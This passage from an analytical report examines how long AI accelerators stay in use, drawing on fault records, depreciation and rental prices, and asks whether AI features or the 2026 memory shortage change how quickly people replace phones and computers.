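Replacement therefore saves no electricity at the site, where the operator still uses 10 megawatts but does four times as much work. If the amount of work stayed the same, 1,250 new accelerators could do it with 2.5 megawatts, saving about 66,000 megawatt-hours a year. The environmental argument for replacement depends on that fixed amount of work, while the commercial argument depends on doing more work with the same power. In the commercial case, replacement saves electricity only if the extra work would otherwise have been done elsewhere on old chips, using another 30 megawatts. If customers order the extra work because computing has become cheaper, it is a rebound effect.

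Rajgopal points out that new chips may also need new buildings, power equipment and cooling. An operator who has to rebuild much of the site will wait longer to replace chips than the table suggests, and the rebuilding has its own embodied impact.

### Durability against efficiency

Keeping an accelerator in use gets more work from the resources that went into making it, but forgoes the electricity savings of a newer model. Retiring it has the opposite effect. Selling it to a company with spare power does not avoid this tradeoff, because the old chip keeps using electricity elsewhere.

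Huang has used both arguments. He tells lenders that Nvidia's chips will be productive for eight years, and he tells investors that performance per watt must keep rising because power limits revenue. Nadella has also made statements that support each side. He spoke at DealBook about keeping old hardware productive, but a year earlier he had defended Microsoft's decision to pause some data-centre construction. One of his reasons, according to eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*, was to avoid getting stuck with old hardware.

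These positions are compatible, because an old chip takes the place of a new one only where power is scarce and new chips are available. 박 reports that operators have been adding new GPUs while keeping old ones for inference, because demand exceeds supply.

A high price for computing therefore does not always extend the life of old chips, as Huang and Musk suggest. In the example, the operator replaces the old fleet when the price is $5,000 and keeps it when the price is $1,000. Better models and a general shortage of computing raise the value of work on every chip. At a site with limited power, new chips gain more because they do more work per watt. Software that makes all chips 40% faster would still leave the new ones four times as productive per watt as the old ones. An improvement protects an old chip from replacement only if it helps that chip more than its successor, or if the successor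 is unavailable.

Even where old chips stay in use, the total burden may grow. An operator who keeps 10,000 accelerators and adds 5,000 avoids an obsolescence effect but increases the direct effect, which now includes making the new chips and powering all 15,000.

### Savings elsewhere

Neither a long-lived chip nor an efficient one answers the charge of induction. The net-benefit argument addresses that charge by comparing totals. Let S be the burden that AI avoids elsewhere in the economy, D its direct effects, I the extra consumption it induces and O the burden of the equipment it makes obsolete. The net benefit is

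S − (D + I + O)

Those who make the argument believe that this is positive, or could become so.

They can point out that computing is small compared with the activities it might improve. Data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so cutting all other electricity use by slightly more than that percentage would offset them entirely, before counting any fuel saved in transport, heating or industry. A modest improvement across much of the economy could therefore outweigh large growth in data centres.

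Companies that sell or use such applications are among those who make this case. Google and Shayp benefit commercially when people regard AI as a way to save resources, and DeepMind's lower cooling bill and Shayp's detection of water leaks are both examples of S. Researchers without products to sell hold similar views about particular applications, as the many favourable studies in Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill's review indicate, though those who develop an application may still have a professional interest in its success.

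The argument's arithmetic is sound, and a count that includes the parcels AI induces should also include the water it saves. But S is as hard to establish as I, since both need a baseline without AI. Estimates of S also tend to start from applications designed to save resources, whereas I includes advertising, oil exploration and everything else firms do with AI.

Even if AI's resource savings exceeded its burden overall, they would not justify every part of that burden. The software that controls a cooling plant may need very little computing, so its savings don't justify running a shopping assistant on thousands of accelerators. Likewise, if AI saves 100 units of some resource but wastes 20 by making working equipment obsolete, the net benefit is 80, and preventing that waste would raise it to 100.

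## How long AI accelerators stay in use

Jensen Huang's eight years and Michael Burry's two to three are both estimates of how long an accelerator is worth running. People defend such estimates with varied evidence, such as breakdowns, software support, accounting schedules and rental prices. The evidence on breakdowns is the most detailed, because several operators of large clusters have published their fault records. It suggests that most accelerators can work for well over three years. Much less is known about when operators retire accelerators that still work, since no large operator publishes how many it retires at each age.

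### Interruptions and replacements

The best-known fault record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The causes include 148 faulty GPUs, 72 faults in the GPUs' main memory, 54 software bugs and 35 faulty network switches or cables. The paper lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the unexpected stops, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. With that correction, GPU problems of all kinds caused 64% of the unexpected stops, not 58.7%.

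One fault can stop the whole job because the chips work in step and each needs results from the others. The software then restarts the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and the job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. These figures don't measure how many chips Meta had to throw away, because a chip that stops a job may work again after a reset or go back to the supplier for repair.

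If, pessimistically, each of the 220 stops blamed on a faulty GPU or its memory destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, three quarters of them would still work after three years and more than half after six. Failures might become more common as chips age, but a 54-day record is too short to show this.

Meta later reported a lower rate of interruptions. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each. Memory faults became the leading cause of interruptions, at 22.9%, while faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, previously the leading cause, accounted for 7.4%. Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement partly to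 earlier fixes and partly to "aggressive isolation" of malfunctioning GPUs. The lower interruption rate may therefore mean that Meta removes suspect chips sooner rather than that fewer chips fail.

Several interruptions can also come from one machine. In the same job, 37 interruptions involved corrupted numbers, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Other interruptions were unrelated to worn-out chips. A firmware bug prevented some storage drives from saving data, and rebooting usually fixed faults in the operating system.

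The number of interruptions also depends on how an operator runs the job. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between interruptions for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,100 GPU-hours per interruption. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs, or 30,000 GPU-hours per interruption.

| Job | Time between interruptions | GPU running time per interruption |
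|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | 0.9 years |
| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 5.8 years |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

If every interruption meant that a GPU had permanently failed, the chips would last 11 months on average in the smallest job and more than nine years in another. Differences in the chips are unlikely to explain this tenfold gap. The last row also shows how someone could arrive at a lifetime of about three years by counting every interruption as a permanent failure, when most would be crashes from which the job recovers.

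### Errors on Delta and Summit

Error logs are an even less reliable guide to replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications. In 855 days from January 2022, its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, or about 75 each. But 38,905 of these were memory errors of a single type, and one GPU produced 99% of them. Another 18,876 were errors from the unit that manages memory addresses, which can also be caused by a bug in a user's program. Operators can clear most of the errors with a reset or a reboot.

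A better sign of permanent damage is a double-bit error, in which two bits of the same memory word flip at once. The GPU can detect such an error but not correct it. GPUs of this generation have spare rows of memory and can swap one in for a damaged row, so many keep working. On Delta, six GPUs had double-bit errors and four had a swap fail, mostly while staff were still testing the cluster. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these GPUs afterwards. The two groups may overlap, so that is at most ten GPUs, or 1.2% of the total, in more than two years.

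The count covers only memory faults, and Delta's GPUs were used fairly lightly, with the A100s busy about 51% of the time and the A40s about 40%. Even so, faults took up staff time. One failure in a GPU's control processor put a server out of service for 23 hours while other jobs finished and staff restarted it. On average, each server was available 99.5% of the time.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had far more GPUs, and they were older. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined its 27,756 V100s from January 2020 to May 2022 and counted 295 double-bit errors on 112 of them (0.4%). Errors on the same GPU tended to come in streaks, with a median gap of 20 hours. The laboratory decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had more than one such error.

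The monthly number of double-bit errors stayed roughly level over the period, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out. However, Oles and colleagues found that GPUs with heavier long-term use were more prone to memory corruption, as were those whose power consumption swung sharply. The errors did not correlate significantly with high temperatures, which critics often blame. AI companies use their chips heavily, and large training jobs make power demand rise and fall together across thousands of chips, so Summit's GPUs may have been somewhat more reliable than theirs.

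### Titan's failures

Titan, the supercomputer that Summit replaced, had the most troubling record. According to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Oak Ridge had to rework Titan's 18,688 GPUs three times in nearly seven years, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. The study covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use and finds that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat.

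Two later works use data from this machine to estimate very different GPU lifespans. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the average time to failure at about 2.8 years and so assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year. If that rate were constant, only about 41% of GPUs would survive three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* uses the study's survival curves for the best-cooled GPUs, which show that over 95% lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions in this group survived, as did over 60% of those in the warmest.

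Cooling accounts for part of the gap, because Goedecke deliberately leaves out the GPUs with poor cooling. How *GATE* calculated its average may account for more. If 10 out of 100 GPUs fail at an average age of 2.8 years, and the other 90 are still running when the machine closes, the average describes only the 10 that failed. *GATE* also states that replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, which is impossible on a machine that closed in 2019. The survival curves are better evidence, and they show that a well-cooled GPU can run for six years. The repairs show that a faulty design can force an operator to replace parts much sooner.

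Titan's chips date from 2012, and newer ones draw far more power, but chips do not seem to be getting less reliable with each generation. *TrainMover* cites a finding that the H100 runs twice as long between failures as the A100.

### The source of "one to three years"

In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that GPUs in data centres last only one to three years, depending on how heavily operators use them. Its source was a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, which quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect expected GPUs that had spent one or two years under constant heavy load to last "three years at most".

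Goedecke traced the quotation and suspects that it came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. These insiders have a reason to sound certain, and someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it. GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* reports that Google called the comments about service life inaccurate. Google rents out GPUs, so it had an interest in denying them, but the original claim came with no data that anyone could check.

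BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim and adds that even lightly used data-centre GPUs last five years at most. Other evidence contradicts both limits. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

These statements have weaknesses too. The old TPUs show that some chips survive for eight years, but not what share do. AWS could have replaced failed chips inside its A100 servers without retiring a server, or it may have a stock of unused A100s to draw on, as Goedecke suggests. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, so the youngest were about two years old when AWS made the claim.

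### When suppliers withdraw support

A working accelerator is of little use to most customers if it cannot run current software. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA, its programming platform, without support for the Volta generation, which includes the V100 from 2017. Owners can keep using these chips with earlier versions of CUDA, but they miss later improvements and may be unable to run programs that need the new version.

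Cloud companies have withdrawn old models at similar ages. In 2023, Microsoft Azure retired its servers with the K80 (launched in 2014) and the P100 (2016). It retired those with the V100 in September 2025. Google Cloud ended support for the K80 in May 2024. Customers could rent these models for seven to ten years after launch, which is closer to Huang's eight years than to Burry's two to three.

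A chip model's support life starts at its launch, but the life of a particular chip starts when its owner installs it. If Nvidia stopped supporting the A100 in 2028, eight years after its launch, a chip bought in 2024 would have had only four years of support, compared with eight for one bought in 2020. So an operator that buys a model late in its production run faces a higher risk of obsolescence.

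The withdrawal of chips from a cloud service does not show what happens to them afterwards, either. Microsoft could scrap its V100s, sell them or use them for its own work. It may also have an economic reason for withdrawing them, such as low demand for the service or a need for space for newer hardware.

Operators also have their own support costs. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Heterogeneous Fleet* quotes a blog post in which Meta's engineers complain about installing five or six new types of hardware every year. Work is hard to move from one type to another, so some machines are underused, and software engineers struggle to write programs for them all. This gives an operator a reason to retire an old type completely even if each chip still earns more than its electricity costs. It also limits cascading, because an old chip can take over less demanding work only if someone adapts the software.

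### What company accounts show

Large technology companies lengthened the depreciation periods of their servers just before and during the early AI boom. Amazon moved from three years to four in January 2020 because, according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, it had found that it could use its servers for more than three years. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. The companies based these changes mostly on experience with servers that had no accelerators.

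In early 2025 Amazon and Meta, which were both buying large numbers of Nvidia's chips, changed the book life of some of their servers and networking equipment in opposite directions. Amazon cut it from six years to five, telling investors that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta extended it from five years to five and a half, which it expected to reduce its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion.

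Amazon's explanation comes close to describing an obsolescence effect, because the company attributes the shorter useful life of its equipment to progress in AI. Amazon also retired some servers and networking equipment early and recorded about $920 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of 2024. Early retirement is stronger evidence than a changed estimate because it takes equipment out of use. But Amazon did not say how much of the equipment contained accelerators, how old it was or whether anyone else used it afterwards.

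Burry's estimate of $176 billion in understated depreciation depends on his assumption about the chips' economic life. If a company spreads the cost of $90 billion of chips over six years instead of three, its profits are a total of $45 billion higher over the first three years and $45 billion lower over the next three. While purchases are growing quickly, the postponed charges coming due on older chips are small compared with those being postponed on new ones, so profits can remain higher for years.

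Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It said that its customers depreciate their GPUs over four to six years based on how long the chips last and how much they are used, and that A100s still run at high utilisation and earn good margins. Nvidia was defending its own product, but its point about the A100 agrees with AWS's statement. *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), an analysis by theCUBE Research published by SiliconANGLE, also concluded that GPUs last considerably longer than many critics claim.

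Neither side's accounting argument shows when chips leave service, because book life is only an estimate. Book life also applies to broad classes of equipment, so one figure may cover accelerators, ordinary servers and network switches.

A company that scraps chips before their book value reaches zero has to record a loss, but the absence of large losses is weak evidence that old chips are still in use. As Rajgopal explains, a company under US rules has to write equipment down if the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of it falls below its book value. The test usually applies to a group of assets rather than to each chip, so a group with many profitable new accelerators can pass even if some of its old ones are idle.

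### Rents, resale prices and retirements

Rental prices show more directly whether an old accelerator is still worth running. When Amazon introduced its A100 servers in 2020, it charged about $4.10 an hour for each chip. Its H100 servers started at about $12.30 per chip-hour in 2023. In June 2025 Amazon cut the A100 price by 33%, to about $2.75, and the H100 price by 44%, to about $6.90. These are list prices for customers without a long-term commitment, and many smaller cloud companies charged much less.

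The H100 lost more of its price in two years than the A100 did in almost five. The H100 came out during a severe chip shortage, which probably inflated its starting price. A falling price does not mean that a chip is near retirement. An A100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1 kilowatt, which costs 8 cents an hour at $80 per megawatt-hour. Even if it rented for $1 an hour, the owner would have about 92 cents left after electricity to pay for space, staff and repairs.

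Huang and Musk both said that the trend reversed in 2026. Musk also claimed that the H100 rents for more than when it was new, but whether that is true depends on the starting price. Amazon's list price for the H100 would have to rise by almost 80% from its June 2025 level to return to where it began. The claim would be easier to meet if the starting price came from a cheaper cloud company or from a year when prices were already low.

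Rajgopal points out that rent is a flow of income, while the resale price of a chip reflects all the rent buyers expect it to earn in future, after costs and risks. If buyers expect the shortage to end next year, a chip may have a high rent and a low resale price. A specialised machine can also be worth much more to its owner than to anyone else. Meta's chips, for example, help choose the advertisements on its services, and their value there does not depend on what other companies would pay for them.

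Rajgopal has tried to find out how old Meta's accelerators are by rebuilding its fleet from public data. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals, and because it does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to interpret. His assumptions are in a public spreadsheet, so other people can test different ones. The reconstruction is a useful check on Meta's accounts, but it cannot replace Meta's own records, because an outsider who knows how many chips Meta has bought still has to assume how many have left the fleet.

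Estimates for other companies have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years, because OpenAI reportedly rents most of them under long contracts. The assumption is reasonable, since a customer under contract has to keep paying even if a better chip appears. But the resulting fleet estimate can't be used as evidence that chips last, because it already assumes they do.

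Supercomputers provide a few complete histories, from installation to closure. Titan ran for nearly seven years. According to 3DTested's *Summit supercomputer set to be retired in November*, Summit was due to close in November 2024 after almost six years, although it had never left the list of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. Oak Ridge had kept Summit running after its successor, Frontier, took first place in 2022. Goedecke says Titan could also have kept running, but that newer hardware was a better use of the money and maintenance work.

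In these two cases, most of the GPUs reached the end of their economic life after six or seven years, before the end of their physical life. But a public laboratory faces different pressures from an AI company. Its funding comes in large projects that may take years to approve, and it does not lose customers if a rival installs faster chips. A commercial operator short of electricity could retire its chips earlier. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's newer B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work.

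### Why today's fleets are young

When purchases are growing fast, the age of the accelerators now in use reveals very little about how long they last. Suppose an operator buys 1,000 accelerators in mid-2020 and doubles its purchases every year. The table gives the number still in use at the end of 2026 if the operator retires every accelerator after three years, and if it retires them after six.

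| Year bought | Number bought | Age at end of 2026 | In use with a three-year life | In use with a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 6.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2,000 | 5.5 years | 0 | 2,000 |
| 2022 | 4,000 | 4.5 years | 0 | 4,000 |
| 2023 | 8,000 | 3.5 years | 0 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 16,000 | 2.5 years | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2025 | 32,000 | 1.5 years | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 2026 | 64,000 | 0.5 years | 64,000 | 64,000 |
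| Total | 127,000 | | 112,000 | 126,000 |

The average age of the accelerators in use is 1.1 years if they last three years and 1.4 years if they last six. Doubling the lifespan adds about four months because three quarters of the accelerators bought since 2020 were bought in the last two years. If the operator had bought the same number every year for a long time, the average age would be 1.5 years with a three-year lifespan and 3 years with a six-year lifespan.

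The small number of discarded AI chips does not show that they last for a long time, since even a three-year life would have removed only 15,000 of the 127,000. A fleet full of recent models also does not show that the operator has scrapped its old ones, because it may never have had many.

The number of retirements is more informative than the average age. In 2026 this operator would retire 8,000 accelerators with a three-year life but only 1,000 with a six-year life. When purchases double every year and each accelerator lasts L years, retirements as a share of that year's purchases are

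retirements ÷ purchases = 1 ÷ 2^L

or 12.5% for three years and 1.6% for six. Most retirements are still to come in either case. The 64,000 accelerators from 2026 would leave service in 2029 or in 2032, and only then would the operator have to deal with used hardware on the scale of its recent purchases.

### Records that could settle the question

An operator could answer the question with a table of the kind that actuaries use for human lifespans. For each model and year of purchase, it would list how many accelerators were in use at the start of each year and how many left service before the end. The retirement rate at age *a* is

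h(a) = accelerators retired at age *a* ÷ accelerators in use at the start of that age

and multiplying together the values of 1 − h(a) for each year up to a given age gives the share that remains in use beyond it. If 1,000 accelerators enter service and 20 leave in the first year, 980 remain. If 49 of those leave in the second year, the rate is 5% and 931 remain. Accelerators that are still running count in every year they have completed, which avoids the mistake of averaging only the ones that have failed.

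The table would need to give the reason each chip was removed, to separate breakdowns from replacement by faster models. Transfers to less demanding work should count as continued use. Sales need their own column, since a chip sold by one company may run for years at another. The operator would also have to report how heavily its old chips are used, because otherwise it could leave idle ones in the racks and count them as in service.

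Rajgopal has called on Meta to publish a fleet table that investors could audit. If the table included retirements by age, it would also help environmental researchers. The A100s that entered service in 2020 would be a good place to start, since they are now about six years old. Burry's estimate was right for that generation if most of them were retired within three or four years, and wrong if nearly all are still in use. Huang's figure of eight years can't be tested on them until 2028.

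Such a table would show how long accelerators last, but to tell whether AI has shortened their lives, researchers would need a comparison, such as the retirement rates of ordinary servers that the same operator bought in the same year. Amazon's records could be especially useful because the company cut the book life of only some of its equipment in 2025. If that equipment left service a year earlier than the rest without breaking down more often, the pace of AI development would be a likely cause.

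## Whether AI makes people replace phones and computers sooner

Unlike a company that owns an accelerator chip, the owner of a phone can't work out what the device earns, and replaces it when it breaks, slows down, stops receiving updates or seems dated beside a newer one. AI could lead people to replace devices sooner if a new feature needs hardware that the old device lacks, or if a company shuts down the remote service a device depends on. In 2026 AI also had the opposite effect, because data centres bought so much memory that phones and computers became scarcer and more expensive.

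### Features that need new hardware

Microsoft announced its Copilot+ PCs in May 2024. Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements* lists what they need beyond what Windows 11 requires: 16 gigabytes (GB) of recent memory (DDR5 or LPDDR5), 256 GB of storage and a processor from an approved list. Each approved processor has a neural processing unit (NPU), a part designed for AI calculations, that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. Microsoft acknowledges that most customers will have to buy new hardware.

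Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI PCs now need faster chips* lists three approved processor families: AMD's Ryzen AI 300, Intel's Core Ultra 200V and Qualcomm's Snapdragon X. Their 2026 successors also meet the threshold. Intel's first laptop processors with an NPU, which went on sale in December 2023, fall short because their NPUs could perform only about 11 trillion operations per second. Intel was already advertising the "AI PC" at the time, but people who bought laptops with these processors for their AI hardware could not use most of the Copilot+ features that arrived six months later.

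According to Microsoft's *Find Windows 11 specs, features, and computer requirements*, the exclusive features include translated captions, better search, several image tools and Recall, which lets users search a record of what has been on their screen. But the Copilot chatbot runs on Microsoft's servers and works on any Windows 11 computer, so people who mainly want a chatbot don't need an NPU.

Apple Intelligence has stricter hardware requirements for phones than for computers. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or newer, and the iPad mini with the A17 Pro. The oldest supported devices have 8 GB of memory. A MacBook Air from November 2020 qualifies, but a standard iPhone 15 from September 2023, which has 6 GB and an older processor than the Pro, does not.

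Apple executives responded to the suspicion that the company had set this cutoff to sell phones. In June 2024 John Giannandrea, then its head of AI, said that the models could in theory run on very old devices, but too slowly to be useful. Greg Joswiak, its head of marketing, argued that a company trying to force upgrades would have excluded older Macs and iPads too. His point about Macs is fair, but Apple also chose how much memory to put in the iPhone 15.

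A hardware limit can be partly a choice. In March 2024 Google said that hardware limitations would keep its small Gemini Nano model off the Pixel 8, which has 8 GB of memory compared with 12 GB in the Pixel 8 Pro. Within weeks it reversed its decision and promised the model to Pixel 8 owners as an option for developers.

Microsoft also relaxed its position during 2026. Allan (2026), in *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake*, reported in June that some Copilot+ features would come to existing PCs with a fast enough Nvidia graphics card. Developers already had access to an early version (Morales (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features with discrete GPUs*). That month Microsoft was selling new Surface computers with 8 GB of memory, half its own minimum for Copilot+ (Endicott (2026), in *Why Microsoft's cheapest new Surfaces might accidentally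 be its best*). By September it had dropped the Copilot+ name even from new Surface models that met the requirements (Morales (2026), in *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years*).

In a forum discussion in December 2025, Microsoft (2025) told a customer that Windows 11 would "absolutely continue to support devices without an NPU". Copilot+ therefore does not change how long those computers will be supported. Its features may, at most, make owners dissatisfied with their computers sooner.

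### The Humane AI Pin

A withdrawn service can end a device's useful life. The Humane AI Pin was a small computer that clipped to clothing. It answered spoken questions, made calls and projected text onto the wearer's palm, and relied on Humane's servers for nearly all of this. It cost $699 plus $24 a month and first reached customers in April 2024.

In February 2025 the computer maker HP agreed to buy Humane's software, patents and other assets for $116 million, but did not take on the Pin. Humane gave owners ten days' notice and switched off the servers on 28 February. The Pins could still show their battery level, but could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Even the earliest customers had been able to use them for less than eleven months. Humane offered refunds only for Pins shipped since 15 November 2024.

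This is almost exactly the mechanism that Hilty and Aebischer described, in which a sole supplier stops providing the information that a device needs. A similar case in December 2024 ended better. Embodied, the maker of an AI robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working. It then released software that let owners run a replacement server themselves. The Pins therefore did not have to become useless when their maker left the business.

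The Verge, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that Humane had shipped only about 10,000 Pins, whereas manufacturers shipped 1.27 billion smartphones in 2025. The Pin was also a new AI product that failed, rather than an established product that AI made obsolete. A phone can still make calls and take photographs if its AI assistant is shut down. The Humane case would matter more if manufacturers began to build ordinary household products whose basic functions needed a remote AI model.

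### Why people buy new devices

Apple released its first AI features in October 2024, shortly after the iPhone 16, and its iPhone revenue for the last three months of that year was about 1% lower than a year earlier. If AI features were causing a wave of early replacement, sales should have risen.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told analysts that the iPhone 16 had done better, relative to the previous year, in markets that had Apple Intelligence than in markets that did not, but he gave no figures. The largest market without it was China, where Apple was also losing customers to Huawei. Apple's revenue in Greater China fell 11% in that quarter. The difference may therefore have had little to do with AI.

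Data on replacement cycles also gives little sign of a surge in replacements. A survey by the consumer site Reviews.org found that Americans kept a smartphone for an average of 29 months in 2025, up from about 22 months in 2016. People were therefore keeping phones longer before AI features existed. But two averages nine years apart cannot show what happened after 2024, or how long people would have kept their phones without AI.

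Survey results on whether AI motivates people to upgrade their phones vary with the question asked. When the technology site CNET asked American smartphone owners what would lead them to upgrade, 18% named AI features in 2024 and 11% in 2025, far fewer than named price or battery life. In late 2024, SellCell, a site that compares trade-in offers, asked owners of AI-capable phones whether AI mattered in their choice. Almost half of the iPhone users said it was important, although 73% of those who had tried Apple Intelligence said it added little or no value.

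SellCell asked about which phone to buy, while CNET's question was closer to whether to buy one. Only decisions about whether and when to buy are relevant to obsolescence. Someone whose phone has broken may choose a new one for its AI features, but AI has not shortened the broken phone's life. Neither survey asked people when they would otherwise have bought a phone.

Sales of AI-capable devices are an even poorer guide to why people buy them. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that AI PCs would make up 31% of that year's PC market. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), from the market research firm IDC, defines an AI PC as any PC with an NPU. The share rises as chipmakers build NPUs into more processors, whether or not customers want them. Likewise, by 2026 Apple had replaced every phone model in its own shops that could not run Apple Intelligence, so someone who wanted only a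 better camera still bought an AI phone.

In January 2026 Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, told *PC Gamer* that consumers were "not buying based on AI" and that AI probably confused them more than it helped. He also said that everything Dell was announcing at the time had an NPU. His account of Dell's customers is more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest in selling AI PCs.

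Sales of AI laptops can far exceed the number of laptops replaced early because of AI. In an imaginary group of 100 buyers, 90 want a new laptop for other reasons and ignore the NPU. Six choose their model for its AI features but would have bought a laptop that month anyway. Four replace a working laptop a year early to get the features. Sales figures would include all 100 AI PCs, and ten buyers might say in a survey that they cared about AI. The obsolescence effect is the four years of use lost through the early replacements, which shortens the group's average replacement cycle by about two weeks.

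### Windows 10 as a rival explanation

PC sales grew in 2025, more likely because Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October than because of AI. Computers running Windows 10 kept working, but they stopped receiving security fixes unless they were enrolled in a paid or temporary extension scheme. Many could not upgrade to Windows 11 because they were too old to meet its hardware requirements.

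The hardware requirements for Windows 11 have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft published them in June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They include a processor from an approved list and a Trusted Platform Module 2.0, a security component that stores encryption keys and helps check that nobody has tampered with the computer's software. Windows 11 needs only 4 GB of memory, a quarter of what a Copilot+ PC needs.

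The end of Windows 10 support is therefore an obsolescence effect in the strict sense, because a software company shortened the support life of working machines, but AI did not cause it. The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that 240 million PCs would be unable to upgrade to Windows 11. In November 2025 Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, put the number at about 500 million. He said another 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not been upgraded. By either figure, many people evidently did not hurry to replace their computers. Microsoft also offered consumers another year of security updates, free for some.

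Support for Windows 10 ended just as manufacturers were promoting AI PCs, so the two causes are hard to separate in sales figures. A company that replaced its old computers in 2025 because of the deadline would often have received machines with NPUs. Sales of AI PCs would therefore have risen that year even if no customer had wanted an AI feature.

Stockpiling was a further cause. In December 2025 IDC expected strong fourth-quarter figures because distributors were filling their warehouses before memory prices rose further.

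### How data centres made phones and PCs scarce

Phones and computers need two kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds the data a device is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. AI servers need far more of both than a phone does. Their accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and earns its makers higher profits.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM in limited factory space. IDC says they moved production towards high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and server memory, and calls this a "zero-sum game" because a silicon wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia accelerator can't be used to make memory for a mid-range phone. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, below the historical norm, while demand from AI was growing much faster. By December 2026, AI customers had secured about half of the available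 memory capacity through contracts and orders, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

Prices rose so quickly that IDC had to revise its forecast for 2026 phone shipments again and again:

| Date of forecast | Change in phone shipments, 2026 | Average phone price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | $465 |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 |
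| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | about $585 |

In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario had smartphone shipments falling by only 5.2%. Two months later, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast a drop more than twice as large. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a 27.6% rise in the average price. The latest forecast, reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), is slightly better for 2026 but much worse for 2027. It has shipments falling from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, when the average price would reach $682.

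Recorded sales have also fallen. Phone shipments fell 22.0% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In a separate count, the research firm Omdia found a 20% fall, to 254.7 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

How much of the fall is due to AI depends on the baseline. IDC's November 2025 forecast implied about 1.26 billion phones in 2026, roughly 170 million more than it now expects. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) attributes some of that gap to the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil prices and transport costs. But the November forecast already allowed for some trouble with memory, so a baseline with no AI boom would have been higher. IDC consistently regards the memory shortage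 as the main cause.

### Cheap phones and expensive ones

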